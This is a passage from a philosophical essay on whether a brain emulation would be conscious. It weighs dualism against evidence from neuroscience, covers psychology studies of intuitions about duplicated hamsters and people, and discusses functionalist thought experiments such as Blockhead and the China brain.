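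Pitts objects that Carroll's evidence comes from particle accelerators, where no dualist expects a soul to act, and compares him to the drunk who looks for his keys under a street light instead of where he dropped them. Page, another physicist, writes in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (2020) that we have virtually no direct evidence on whether the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. Carroll admits that experiments on a few particles do not strictly rule out laws that apply only to complex collections of them.

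Carroll's argument is strong against an ordinary undiscovered force, such as a field that carries thoughts, and Pitts largely agrees with him about that. It is much weaker against a soul that acts only in living brains, because such a soul would not have affected accelerator experiments. A dualist who believes in such a soul will need to find signs of it in brains.

### Injured, stimulated and anaesthetised brains

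Elisabeth had raised another problem in June 1643. If the soul can exist without the body, she asked, why do people who reason well lose the ability when they suffer from "the vapours", a bodily disorder then blamed for clouding the mind? Neurologists have since described many cases in which brain damage impairs the mind, often affecting one ability and sparing others.

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy. When the psychologist Brenda Milner examined him in 1955, he scored 112 on an intelligence test, which is above average, but he told her it was March 1953 and he was 27. He could hold a conversation and then forget it had taken place. Milner later had him practise tracing a star he could see only in a mirror. He got better at it over three days, though he insisted each time that he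 had never done it before.

Brain damage can change a person's character as well. In 2003 the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a 40-year-old man who had developed a sexual interest in children for the first time. He knew that acting on it was wrong, but he could not restrain himself. Doctors found a tumour pressing on the front of his brain. The urges went away after surgeons removed it and came back when it regrew. Conscience and self-control are among the traits that many people would be most likely to attribute to the soul.

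Whether brain damage causes unconsciousness depends on where the damage is as well as how much tissue is lost. MacKay (1985) notes in *Machines, Brains, and Persons* that damage to small structures deep in the brain can leave someone unconscious, whereas surgeons can remove large areas of the outer cortex from a patient who stays awake.

Surgeons often keep patients awake and apply small currents to the brain to find the areas they must not cut. Wilder Penfield, who did this in Montreal from the 1930s, could make people move a hand, see lights or feel tingling. In 1963 he and Phanor Perot reported that 40 of 520 patients whose temporal lobes he had stimulated had heard voices or music or relived what seemed to be scenes from their past. Penfield nevertheless came to favour dualism. When he made a patient's hand move, the patient would say that Penfield had done it. He never found a place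 where a current made anyone decide or believe something, and he took this as a sign that the will was not in the brain.

Later experiments weakened Penfield's argument. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported on seven patients having surgery for brain tumours. When they stimulated parts of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, patients felt a strong desire to move an arm or a foot, or to speak. With more current, some believed that they had moved, though their muscles had shown no activity. Stimulating an area further forward made patients move without knowing it. These results contradict Penfield's claim that stimulation never affects the will, although wanting to move is not quite the same as deciding to. A dualist can also say that the current acted on the brain and the brain acted on the soul.

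Anaesthetics remove consciousness, and researchers know some of the molecules involved. Propofol, a common anaesthetic, strengthens the effect of GABA, a neurotransmitter that makes neurons less likely to fire. In 2003 Rachel Jurd and colleagues studied mice born with a single amino acid changed in one type of GABA receptor. At doses of propofol that stopped normal mice from responding, these mice still pulled back a pinched paw. If an immaterial soul does the experiencing, it is puzzling that a drug acting on such receptors stops a person's experience altogether instead of leaving her awake but cut off from her body.

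A dualist might answer that the soul stays awake under anaesthesia but the drugged brain fails to record it. This has some plausibility, because patients sometimes wake during surgery and remember nothing. Anaesthetists can detect this by tightening a cuff around one forearm before giving a muscle-paralysing drug, so that the hand can still move, and then asking the patient to squeeze. In 2017 Robert Sanders and colleagues found that 12 of 260 patients squeezed on request. But whether a patient responds depends on the drug and the dose, and there is no evidence that the other 248 were all awake.

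Split-brain surgery is harder to interpret. To stop epileptic seizures from spreading, surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. In the 1960s Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga tested people after this operation. When they flashed a picture of an object to the left of where a patient was looking, the signal went to the right half of the brain, which in most people cannot speak. The patient would say he had seen nothing, while his left hand, which the right half controls, picked out the object by touch. Sperry concluded that each half had its own conscious mind. If he was right, the surgery had apparently divided the mind, which Descartes thought was impossible.

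More recent work casts doubt on this conclusion. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients who could report, in words or with either hand, whether and where a shape had appeared anywhere in view. Yet they could not say whether shapes on opposite sides were the same. Pinto thinks their perception was divided but their consciousness was not. Gazzaniga and Lukas Volz answered that information may pass between the halves in other ways, for instance through small movements, and that each half has some control over the hand on its own side. In 2025 Tyler Santander and colleagues reported that a patient who had kept about a centimetre of the corpus callosum showed nearly normal coordination between the two halves. Scientists disagree about how many minds a fully split brain has. MacKay, a Christian neuroscientist who tested such patients, found that the halves could pursue conflicting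 goals but saw no sign that the highest level of control had split. Even if he and Pinto are right, this is not evidence for a soul, because the operation leaves the lower parts of the brain connected.

### Whether the brain produces the mind or transmits it

In a lecture on immortality published in 1898, the psychologist William James accepted that thought is a function of the brain, but he distinguished several kinds of function. A kettle produces steam, whereas coloured glass transmits light that comes from elsewhere. James suggested that the brain might transmit consciousness as glass transmits light. Damaging the brain would then change or stop a person's conscious life in this world without destroying the source of consciousness. He added that nobody understood how a brain could produce consciousness, any more than how it could transmit it.

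William James was right that correlation alone cannot rule out his theory that the brain transmits the mind rather than producing it. On either view, brain injuries will affect the mind, and stronger doses of anaesthetic will affect it more. The effects of particular injuries do make his theory less attractive, though. A damaged radio may crackle or go silent, but the damage doesn't make the newsreader forget everything after a certain date while still reasoning well. James, who compared the brain to coloured glass with light passing through it, could reply that memory, language and self-control are among the colours the glass adds. In that case the brain supplies nearly everything that distinguishes one person from another, and only bare consciousness comes from outside. An emulation would then copy most of what makes a person who she is, though nobody could say whether it would be conscious.

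The theories make different predictions if the transmitted mind also affects what people do. Some neurons would then fire when their physical inputs were not sufficient to make them fire, or fail to fire when their inputs were sufficient. Scientists could in principle observe this, and it would be much stronger evidence for a soul than any injury is against one. Cucu believes that the neuroscience of voluntary action probably does show a conspicuous gap in the physical causes. Few neuroscientists share this view, and causes that researchers have not yet traced may still be physical. Other dualists, including the neuroscientist John Eccles, have suggested that the mind could act through quantum events at synapses, which might be matters of chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that chance alone does not solve the problem, since a soul that made any difference would have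 to change the probabilities of these events, and physical conditions may already fix them.

The philosopher Richard Swinburne argues that nobody could have good reason to believe that mental events do not affect the brain. To test this theory, scientists need to know when people have intentions or sensations, and they rely on what people tell them. A report that someone felt a pain is good evidence only if the pain helped to cause the report. If the theory is true, pains never cause reports, so the reports are not good evidence for the theory. Cucu and Pitts mention this as one reason why an interactionist (a dualist who thinks that mind and body affect each other) may refuse to assume closure in brains. The argument is good against people who think that minds are non-physical and don't affect the brain, but not against a physicalist, who thinks that the pain did cause the report because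 the pain was an event in the brain. Swinburne replies that pains and brain events cannot be the same thing, but this needs a further argument.

### Zombies and the laws that tie experience to the brain

The best-known such argument today concerns zombies, which in philosophy are beings physically identical to humans that behave in exactly the same way but have no conscious experience. Carroll sets out the argument in four steps. We can conceive of zombies. What we can conceive of is possible. If zombies are possible, consciousness is not physical, because two people could be physically identical while only one was conscious. So consciousness is not physical. David Chalmers, the argument's leading defender, concludes that property dualism is true.

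Many physicalists deny that whatever we can conceive of is possible, and Arnauld's reply to Descartes about right-angled triangles applies here too. Carroll replies that we can also conceive of a world in which purely physical processes amount to consciousness. If that is possible, then zombies are not, because a copy with the same physical processes would be conscious too. He admits that neither argument is likely to persuade people who find the other convincing. He also points out that a zombie Carroll would have written the same paper, and that zombies would sincerely insist on the redness of the red they saw. If their reports are worthless as evidence of experience, it is hard to see why ours are any better.

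A property dualist who says that experience has effects of its own in the brain denies closure and faces the same difficulties as a believer in souls. Some property dualists hold instead that experience has no effects, a view called epiphenomenalism. On this view, when a woman burns her hand and cries out, the pain does not cause the cry. Others say that experience does cause movements, but that those movements also have sufficient physical causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nothing else we know of in nature works in either of these ways. Russellian monism, named after Bertrand Russell, avoids both positions. Physics describes what mass and charge do but not what they are in themselves, and Russellian monists suggest that experience, or something from which it arises, is what produces these effects. The last three views are all compatible with closure, which is the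 only part of premise 1 that emulation needs.

Property dualism leaves open whether the copy would feel anything, but Chalmers thinks it would. He believes that zombies are possible only in the sense that a world with different laws of nature is possible. He holds that our world has psychophysical laws, basic laws that connect physical systems with experiences, much as other laws connect masses with gravity. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996) he argues that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have experiences of exactly the same kind, a principle he calls organisational invariance. His main argument for it is a thought experiment in which someone's neurons are replaced one by one with silicon chips. If the principle is right and an emulation has the brain's organisation, it has the brain's experiences too. Chalmers applied this reasoning in a 2010 essay to people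 who hope to upload their minds to computers.

A philosopher can reject physicalism and still expect an emulation to be conscious, while a physicalist who identifies pain with the firing of nerve fibres can expect it not to be. A property dualist might instead propose laws that connect experience only with living cells. Under those laws, an emulation would behave exactly like its original but feel nothing. We cannot use the zombie argument to determine which laws we have, because the argument is equally strong under either set.

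## Why people believe in souls, and what they say about perfect copies

Most people who believe in souls have never read an argument for dualism. In the Pew Research Center's 2023-24 Religious Landscape Study, 86 per cent of American adults said that people have a soul or spirit as well as a physical body. In a survey of 36 countries, reported in *Beliefs about the afterlife* (2025), Pew found that many adults think there is definitely or probably life after death, with Europeans among the least likely to think so. Believing in an afterlife is not quite the same as believing in a soul, since some people expect God to raise the body.

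Some psychologists have proposed an explanation of why so many people believe in souls. If they are right, the fact that the belief is common is no reason to think souls exist. They have tested their explanation partly by asking people whether a machine that copied someone's body would also copy the mind.

The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in *Descartes' Baby* (2004) that people believe in souls because they are natural dualists. He thinks that even very young children understand the world in two ways. They expect physical objects to be solid and to move when something pushes them, but they explain people's actions by their goals and feelings. Because these abilities are separate, a person seems to be two things, a body and a mind that occupies it. Our ancestors needed to predict what others would do, and Bloom thinks this dualism was a by-product. A 2004 study by Jesse Bering and David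 Bjorklund fits his view. They told children about a mouse that an alligator had eaten, and the children were more likely to say that the dead mouse still had emotions such as fear than that it was still hungry.

### The duplicated hamster

In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom (2012) showed five- and six-year-olds a machine that seemed to copy things. An experimenter put a toy in one of its two metal boxes and turned the machine on. A few seconds later, the two boxes held identical toys. The children readily said that the machine had copied the toy.

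The children then met a live hamster. The experimenter told them it had a marble in its stomach, a blue heart and a broken back tooth. Each child tickled the hamster and showed it a drawing, and the experimenter whispered the child's name in its ear. After the machine had run again, there was a hamster in each box, because the experimenters had secretly used two from the same litter. The experimenters asked the children whether each hamster had the marble, the heart and the tooth, and whether it remembered the name, the drawing and the tickling.

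Hood wrote in HuffPost that a third of the children thought the machine had failed and that the new hamster had none of the original's properties. The others were more likely to say that it had the original's physical properties than its memories. Scientific American reported that about half the children thought the two hamsters would not share memories, and that about 70 per cent thought so when the experimenter introduced the original by name, as Dax. The children were more willing to believe that the machine had copied a digital camera's recordings than a hamster's memories, so they did not simply think it was bad at copying records of the past.

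The word "remember" may explain part of this. We don't usually say that someone remembers an event unless it happened to them, and nobody had tickled the second hamster. A child who thought the two brains were identical could correctly answer that the copy did not remember being tickled, even if it would seem to the copy that it did. A camera, by contrast, can contain a recording of an event even if it wasn't there. Naming the first hamster might make children say "no" more often just by reminding them that there were two hamsters.

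### What adults say about a duplicated person

Forstmann and Burgmer (2015), in *Adults are intuitive mind-body dualists*, gave adults a written version of the task. Participants read about a future machine that scans every atom of an object and builds an identical one from basic chemical elements. They also read about six of the original's physical traits and six of its mental traits. A hamster, for example, had a scar on his back and a limp, was afraid of a cruel lab intern and vividly remembered his sister. Participants then rated how far each trait applied to the original and to the duplicate, from 1 ("definitely no") to 7 ("definitely yes"), with 4 meaning undecided. In one study, the machine copied either a human scientist or a robot. The average ratings for the duplicates were as follows.

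| What the machine copied | Participants | Physical traits | Mental traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamster with a name | 98 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| Hamster without a name | 58 | 5.63 | 4.45 |
| Human scientist | 67 | 6.26 | 4.92 |
| Robot | 55 | 5.93 | 5.94 |

The robot's "mental" traits were abilities such as solving a complex maths puzzle in under ten milliseconds, and participants thought these would copy just as well as its physical traits. So the gap for hamsters and humans does not come from a general distrust of the machine. The result for the scientist is a little harder to interpret, because participants thought the procedure had affected the original's mind too. Forstmann and Burgmer suggest that knowing what was happening might have troubled him. Even allowing for this, the difference between the original and the duplicate was larger for mental traits (1.05 points) than for physical traits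 (0.48 points), with the duplicate rated lower on both.

Forstmann and Burgmer conclude that most adults remain dualists at heart, whatever science they have learned. But the average rating for the duplicated scientist's mental traits was above 4, so participants on average leaned towards thinking that the copy would have them. If they had all believed that thoughts and memories belong to a soul that no machine can copy, the average should have been close to 1. Some may have believed this while others were confident that the whole mind would be copied.

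The hamster task may also measure something other than belief in souls. When 108 German students did it, their scores were only weakly related to whether they agreed with statements such as that minds can exist independently of bodies (a correlation of 0.22), although the set of statements was not very reliable. In another study, 73 people did the task while remembering either "n63#m1Q" or "1234567". The gap between the duplicate's physical and mental traits was 1.77 points for those with the harder string and 0.90 for those with the easier one. Forstmann and Burgmer infer that dualism is the default and that people need mental effort to correct it, but it may also take effort to keep in mind that the copy is perfect.

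In their last study, they told 150 people that a machine had teleported Jimmy, either by destroying him and building a hamster from new molecules or by taking him apart and reassembling him from his own. With new molecules, the average ratings were 6.15 for his physical traits and 5.30 for his mental ones. With his own, they were 6.47 and 6.10, so the gap between physical and mental ratings was less than half as large. It is hard to see why an immaterial soul should depend on which molecules the body contains. Forstmann and Burgmer suggest that people think of the mind as an essence attached to a creature's own matter. This differs from the claim that minds need a particular kind of material, since the new molecules were of the same kinds as the old ones.

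All these copies were physical duplicates, made of flesh like the original, and someone who doubts that such a copy would have the original's memories would probably doubt it even more of a computer. In 2018 Michael Laakasuo and colleagues asked people about uploading a mind to a computer, but mainly about whether it was morally acceptable. People who were more sensitive to sexual disgust condemned it more, and people who knew more science fiction approved of it more. Surveys like these can show what people think about copied minds, which helps in predicting how the public would treat an emulation, but they aren't evidence about whether the scientist's duplicate would remember anything, because the participants have no special knowledge of how such a duplicate would turn out. Philosophers polled on whether uploading is a way to survive disagree too.

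### Thoughts that survive death but not copying

Iris Berent, a psychologist at Northeastern University, asks people which of a person's traits would appear in a replica of the body, and which would remain if the person somehow continued to exist after death (Cognitive Science Society, *How to tell a dualist?*). She compares thoughts, such as knowing the difference between good and bad, with traits that people easily link to the body, such as seeing, walking and being angry. In *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology* (2023), she reports that people consider thoughts especially likely to persist after death and especially unlikely to appear in the replica.

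The two answers together are better evidence of dualism than either alone. Someone who only doubted that the machine could copy something as delicate as a thought would have no reason to expect thoughts to outlast the body.

Berent has also tested Bloom's idea that people become dualists because of how they understand other minds. If he is right, people who find other minds harder to read, as many psychologists think autistic people do, should be less dualist. Northeastern University's *Research shows idea that mind and body are separate is natural* (2022) reports that autistic participants were more likely than others to expect thoughts to transfer to the replica, and that only the non-autistic participants thought a person's thoughts would persist after death. These results fit Bloom's account but do not confirm it, because autistic people differ from others in many ways and researchers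 dispute how far autism involves difficulty understanding other minds.

### Whether dualism is the default

Like the children Bering and Bjorklund studied, people in different cultures are often more likely to say that a dead person still has knowledge and desires than that she still has bodily states. But this does not show that most of them expect the mind to survive. If 30 per cent of people think the dead can love and 10 per cent think the dead can be hungry, there is such a difference even though most people think both abilities end at death.

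Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, in *Intuitive dualism and afterlife beliefs* (2021), studied six populations, including some non-Western societies. Participants were more likely to say that mental states continue after death than that bodily ones do, but most participants in every culture usually answered that the mental states had ended. The researchers therefore propose that the default is "intuitive materialism", on which mental states end when the body dies, though they still think human psychology makes dualist thinking possible.

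A larger study gave more mixed results. In *Does She Still Love and Feel Hungry?*, Hoogeveen, Altay and colleagues asked 10,195 people in 24 countries about a grandmother who had just died. About 59 per cent said she could still love, 42 per cent that she could still know things and 5 per cent that she could still be hungry. A third said she could still hear, although only 11 per cent thought her brain still worked. The share who thought she could still love ranged from 28 per cent in Turkey to 82 per cent in China and Singapore. Yet in most countries the most common response was that everything they were asked about had stopped. Participants were more likely to say that something continued if they had read that a priest, rather than a doctor, spoke to her grandson.

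Children's answers also suggest that people learn some of this. In *Understanding mortality and the life of the ancestors* (2008), Rita Astuti and Paul Harris report that seven-year-olds in Madagascar consistently said that bodily and mental processes end at death, while five-year-olds gave no consistent answers. Astuti and Harris think children develop a biological idea of death and, separately, a religious one in which death begins a new kind of existence.

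These findings count against the claim that everyone starts out expecting to survive death more than they count against the claim that everyone starts out as a dualist. Someone can think that the mind is not physical but still needs a living body, and so ends when the body dies. The experiments with copies test for this kind of dualism more directly, but they don't make clear whether people are thinking about souls, original molecules or who really met the intern.

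### Whether explaining the belief undermines it

Suppose Bloom is right that a habit of thinking about minds and bodies separately leads people to believe in souls. Critics of the belief can then argue as follows.

- People believe in souls mainly because of this habit.
- They would have the habit whether or not souls existed.
- If people would hold a belief whether or not it was true, the fact that they hold it is no evidence that it is true.
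- Therefore the popularity of belief in souls is no evidence that there are souls.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Its claim about evidence follows from a rule of probability. If widespread belief in souls were 90 per cent likely if souls exist and 45 per cent likely if they don't, learning that the belief is widespread should double the odds that souls exist. If widespread belief were 90 per cent likely either way, the odds should stay the same.

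The cross-cultural evidence makes it doubtful that the habit is the main cause. Hoogeveen and colleagues found that more people said they believed in an afterlife when asked directly than said that the grandmother's states continued after her death, which suggests that many had learned the belief from their religion. The critic can adapt her argument by asking whether parents and priests would have taught the same thing if there were no souls. But then she needs to explain how the teaching began, and experiments with hamsters do little to explain that.

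A believer in souls can also deny that people would have this habit of thought if souls did not exist. If Descartes was right, the soul does all our thinking, so without souls nobody would have any habits of thought. The critic will reply that a brain could produce the habit alone. That is probably true, but the reply depends on the evidence that nothing non-physical acts in the brain. The debunking argument therefore adds little to that evidence, though it does prevent believers from citing the popularity of their view as counterevidence.

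A common objection is that a belief's origin does not make it false. That is correct, but the argument above does not conclude that souls don't exist. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake that seized its own tail. He was right about the ring, but the dream was not evidence for it, and chemists accepted the idea because experiments supported it. Likewise, a good argument for the soul would still be good if its author had first believed in souls for a bad reason.

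Some philosophical arguments for dualism do rely on what seems possible or obvious, and these are more vulnerable to psychological explanations of why it seems so. Descartes's argument in the *Meditations* depends on his ability to conceive of himself without a body. If Bloom's habit explains why this is so easy to conceive, the ease is little evidence that it is possible. In *Consciousness isn’t “hard”—it’s human psychology that makes it so!* (2024), Berent similarly claims that the sense that consciousness could not be physical comes from unconscious biases. Even if she is right about the source of that sense, consciousness might still not be physical.

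Many people find it easy to imagine that a Martian with silicon in place of neurons could be in pain, which helps make premise 2, that organisation and not material makes a mind, seem plausible. The same habit of thinking of minds as separable from bodies may make this easy to imagine. If that habit is a reason to distrust the intuition that we have souls, it is also a reason to distrust the intuition about the Martian. Physicalists can defend premise 1 with evidence from physics and physiology, which does not depend on what anyone finds easy to imagine. Functionalists rely much more on imagined cases to defend premise 2, so unreliable intuitions would weaken their case more.

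## Functionalism: which relations make a mind

Functionalists agree that a mental state depends on its causes and effects, but they disagree about which causes and effects matter. Some count only how a person responds to her surroundings, while others also count what happens between individual neurons. Separating these versions makes it easier to test premise 2 of the emulation argument, that organisation and not material makes a mind.

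### A vending machine in two materials

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and takes only nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents). His description consists of two states, S1 and S2, and a table of what the machine does in each.

| | In S1 | In S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone inserts a nickel | Gives nothing and goes to S2 | Gives a Coke and goes to S1 |
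| Someone inserts a dime | Gives a Coke and stays in S1 | Gives a Coke and a nickel and goes to S1 |

One engineer might build this machine out of brass. A sliding bar starts on the left, a nickel knocks it to the right, and a second nickel knocks it back and releases a can. Another might use a circuit whose voltage is low at first and high after one nickel. The brass machine is in S2 when its bar is on the right, and the electronic one is in S2 when its voltage is high. A bar's position and a voltage have little in common physically, but both count as S2 because of how they relate to coins, cans and the machine's other state.

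We need S1 to explain S2 and S2 to explain S1, so we avoid circularity by describing both at once. We say that there are two states such that a nickel takes the machine from the first to the second, a nickel inserted in the second state produces a Coke, and so on through the table. S2 is then the second of these states. Philosophers call this kind of description a Ramsey sentence, after the mathematician Frank Ramsey. It mentions coins and cans but doesn't name the inner states.

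Block applies the method to a deliberately silly theory of pain, in which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and makes people say "ouch", and worry makes them wrinkle their brows. The Ramsey sentence replaces the words "pain" and "worry" with the claim that there are two states, where skin damage causes the first, the first causes an "ouch" and the second, and the second causes a wrinkled brow. Anyone in the first state is in pain. This definition isn't circular, because it describes the two states without using either word.

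Block points out that someone could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a brow and a recorded "ouch" that fits this definition and feels nothing. Functionalists would agree, but they think some much richer theory of the mind would fit only things that can be in pain.

### Putnam's tables and Lewis's roles

Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, suggested that pain is a state of a whole organism, and that we could describe the organism with a vastly larger table. His table gives probabilities, so the same input in the same state may lead to different results. He thought any creature capable of pain would need something like preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sense organs that normally signal damage to its body. It would be in pain when it received these signals, which it would strongly prefer to avoid. Putnam offered this as a scientific hypothesis, not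 an account of what the word "pain" means.

This view, machine functionalism, has a problem with people who are in several mental states. The Coke machine is always in exactly one of its two states, but a woman can have a headache, want coffee and believe that it is Tuesday all at once. If each combination is one state in her table, a headache with a desire for coffee is a different state from a headache with a desire for tea, and the table doesn't show that both include a headache. Most later functionalists therefore describe a mind as many states that a person can be in at the same time and that affect one another.

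The Australian philosopher David Armstrong and the American philosopher David Lewis developed theories of this sort. Lewis defined a mental state as whatever state occupies a certain causal role, meaning that it has the right connections to stimuli, behaviour and other mental states. He took the roles from common knowledge, such as the fact that people in pain usually want it to stop. Other functionalists, called psychofunctionalists, take them from scientific psychology.

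Lewis and Putnam also disagree about what pain is. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, compares pain to a carburettor, the part of an older car engine that mixes petrol with air. We could say that to be a carburettor is to do that job, or that the carburettor is the object that does the job, which may be one kind of object in a Ford and another in a Mercedes. Putnam thought of pain in the first way and concluded that it is not a brain state. Lewis thought of it in the second way and concluded that human pain is a brain state, because a brain state plays that role in humans. Block replies that even on Lewis's view, what all pains have in common is their role.

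Lewis complicated his theory in *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), so that whether an emulation can be in pain depends on which population we group it with. He wanted to allow for a madman who is in pain but reacts to it in none of the usual ways, and for a Martian who reacts as we do but whose pain consists of fluid filling cavities in his feet. So he held that someone is in pain if he is in the state that plays the role of pain in normal members of the appropriate population. An emulation grouped with other emulations can be in pain, as the Martian can, but one grouped with humans cannot, because the relevant state is then a neural one that no computer is ever in. Lewis preferred populations in which the creature is not exceptional, so he could group the emulation with other emulations. This would be slightly awkward for someone who also wants to say that the emulation is a human.

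### From behaviour to living tissue

In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar arranges theories of mind by how much they require for something to have a mind. The last column of this table applies to an emulation that really has the brain's organisation and controls a suitable body.

| View | What a mind requires | Would the emulation have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviourism | The right dispositions to behave | Yes |
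| Input-output functionalism | A natural or artificial brain whose outputs depend on its inputs in the right way | Yes |
| Mainstream functionalism | The right processing between input and output as well, roughly neuron by neuron | Yes |
| Organicism | The right biological processes in a living organism | No |

The emulation claim therefore requires mainstream functionalism or something more permissive. Its defenders can deny that behaving like a human is enough for having a mind, since an emulation also copies the nervous system's internal processes, but they must reject organicism. Pelczar cites Block as an organicist because Block has written that the only systems we are sure are sentient work mainly by electrochemical signals, and that it would be foolish to assume this does not matter.

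Pelczar counts Lewis and Armstrong as input-output functionalists. This is disputable, because they define a mental state partly by its relations to other mental states, and Block treats such relations as a requirement on what happens inside a system.

Philosophers often separate the two kinds of functionalism with an imaginary being named Blockhead, after Block. In Pelczar's version, surgeons replace someone's brain with a computer that works through an enormous set of spreadsheets. Each row contains a possible pattern of signals from the sense organs, a pattern to send to the muscles, and the number of the next sheet to open. The computer finds the row that matches the current signals, sends that row's pattern to the muscles, and opens the next sheet. Somebody has filled in the sheets so that the body always does what it would have done with the original brain. With only one sheet, the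 body would respond to the same signals in the same way every time and could never learn.

Nobody could build Blockhead. Suppose the senses could send only one of two patterns, ten times a second. After half a minute there would be 2³⁰⁰ possible histories of signals, and each would need its own sheet. That is about 10⁹⁰ sheets for that moment alone, and the observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms.

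Input-output functionalists think that Blockhead would have a mind just like the original person's. Mainstream functionalists think it would have no mind, and Block said it had the intelligence of a toaster. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson argue that its states depend on one another in the wrong way. A person's thoughts on Monday affect what she says on Tuesday, whereas somebody wrote all of Blockhead's responses in advance, and the only thing that changes is which sheet is open.

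Pelczar replies that the open sheet does depend on which sheets were open before. He also doubts that it matters whether someone wrote the responses in advance. He imagines a demon who has listed every state Pelczar's brain could be in and consults the list to move the brain from each state to the next. Pelczar thinks he would still have all his beliefs. That seems plausible, but he would also still have a brain with many parts in different states at each moment, whereas Blockhead has only a sheet number.

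Pelczar also argues for his view from evolution. He says natural selection shaped brains mainly for how they make bodies behave, and also mainly for thinking. He infers that thinking consists in the brain's input-output properties. He acknowledges that a mainstream functionalist can answer that thinking is partly a matter of how the brain produces behaviour. Some functionalists say that an intelligent system must avoid hopelessly long searches, and Blockhead doesn't. Pelczar compares this to denying that warm-blooded animals regulate their temperature on the grounds that they use more energy to do it than cold-blooded ones.

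Mainstream functionalists cannot exclude Blockhead by appealing to a table of states alone. Suppose a Coke machine has a separate card for every sequence of coins anyone might insert. It never returns to the same card, but we can count every card on which a nickel buys nothing as S1 and every card on which a nickel buys a Coke as S2. Grouped this way, the cards follow Block's table exactly. A similar grouping works for Blockhead if the original brain is deterministic, because the history of signals then determines which state the brain would have reached. To deny that Blockhead has a mind, a functionalist should require a mind to have many separate parts that affect one another, as neurons do. A neuron-by-neuron emulation is supposed to have such parts, so its defenders can leave the argument about Blockhead unresolved.

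### Whether different materials can realise the same mind

Putnam's main argument for multiple realisability concerns animals. If pain is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain, then mammals, reptiles and octopuses must all be in that state when they are in pain, and only creatures that can feel pain could ever be in it. The same must hold for every other mental state. If a woman and an octopus can both be hungry, but hunger has a different physical basis in each, then hunger is not a type of brain state. Putnam admitted that evolution sometimes produces the same structure twice, as with the eyes of octopuses and mammals, but he thought it very unlikely that this had happened for every mental state. He added that we judge animals to be hungry by their behaviour, and that similar behaviour is better evidence of similar organisation than of similar chemistry.

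Two things made of different stuff can still share a physical property. Jaegwon Kim noted that wood and metal can be at the same temperature because their molecules can have the same average energy. Perhaps all pains share a physical property too. Block replies that anyone who thinks so should try to name one. This is hard even for all possible Coke machines in state S2, since the parts of such a machine could be in different countries and communicate by radio.

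Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro doubt that there are many real cases of multiple realisation. One problem is that people often describe mental states loosely and brain states in detail, as when they say that the octopus and the woman are both hungry but have different neurons. If we describe their hunger as precisely as their neurons, it probably differs too, and if we describe their brains as broadly as their hunger, the two may be in the same general kind of neural state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neuroscientists classify brain states more broadly than early physicalists assumed. Shapiro has also argued that steel and aluminium corkscrews of the same design are not multiple realisations of a corkscrew, because the metal makes no difference to how they pull out corks.

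This weakens Putnam's evidence from animals, but the emulation claim requires only that engineers could realise the same mind twice, not that nature has done so. The corkscrew example may even help the claim. An emulation would resemble the aluminium corkscrew if the computer's parts did everything that matters to thinking in the way neurons do it. Even a physicalist who identifies pain with a broad kind of neural state might then count the emulation as being in pain. She could instead insist that the kind includes only biological cells, but would then need to explain why the cells matter when their organisation is the same.

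The philosopher Rosa Cao offers such an explanation without giving up functionalism. The parts of the nervous system do much more than send electrical impulses. Some neurons, for example, release nitric oxide, a gas that passes through membranes and affects nearby cells they share no synapse with. The more of these jobs matter, the fewer materials can do them all, and perhaps only living tissue can. Pelczar contrasts this with Block's view that biology contributes something that is not functional. Someone who agrees with Cao can accept premise 2 and still deny that a computer could have a brain's organisation.

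A programmer could include the nitric oxide in an emulation by calculating its concentration at each point. Cao's argument is therefore most troublesome for the proposal to put a silicon part among real neurons, because those neurons would need real gas. Whether calculated gas can do in an emulation what real gas does in a brain depends on premise 3, that a running emulation really has the brain's organisation.

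### The population of China

Block has a more direct argument against premise 2. He imagines a body that looks human but has a group of little men in its head instead of a brain. A panel of lights shows them the incoming signals from the senses, and a card on the wall shows the current state of the system. Each man handles one box of a huge machine table. For instance, if the card shows G and light 17 comes on, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to M. He needs to know only this rule. Together, the men carry out a table that describes a particular person.

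In a more practical version, the government of China gives the job to its citizens, who numbered about a billion when Block was writing. They communicate with each other and with an artificial body by radio, and satellites display the state card in the sky. The system runs for an hour, which is long enough for it to have the person's organisation, because organisation includes what the system would have done with other inputs. People often retell the story with each citizen playing a neuron. That would be closer to an emulation, but each of today's roughly 1.4 billion citizens would have to play about sixty neurons to match a human brain.

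Block argues that if pain is just a state in the table, then anything in that state is in pain. The Chinese system could be in that state, but it is doubtful that the system as a whole feels anything, whatever the individual citizens feel. So it is doubtful that pain is just a state in the table. This doubt counts against premise 2. It doesn't affect premise 1, because nobody in the story has to have a soul, or premise 3, because the citizens really do affect one another in the pattern the table requires.

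One functionalist reply is that the system would be too slow to have a mind, since nobody could hold a conversation with it. Block answers that we might meet intelligent creatures who seemed almost motionless until we watched them in time-lapse films.

Putnam had already proposed that a creature that can feel pain must not have parts that are themselves organised to feel pain. He wanted to avoid counting a swarm of bees as one creature that feels pain, but his rule would also exclude the Chinese system. In response, Block imagines tiny people who fly spaceships that behave exactly like electrons and protons. A settler who ate food made of this matter for a few years would eventually consist mostly of crewed spaceships. She would surely still feel pain, so Putnam's rule seems wrong.

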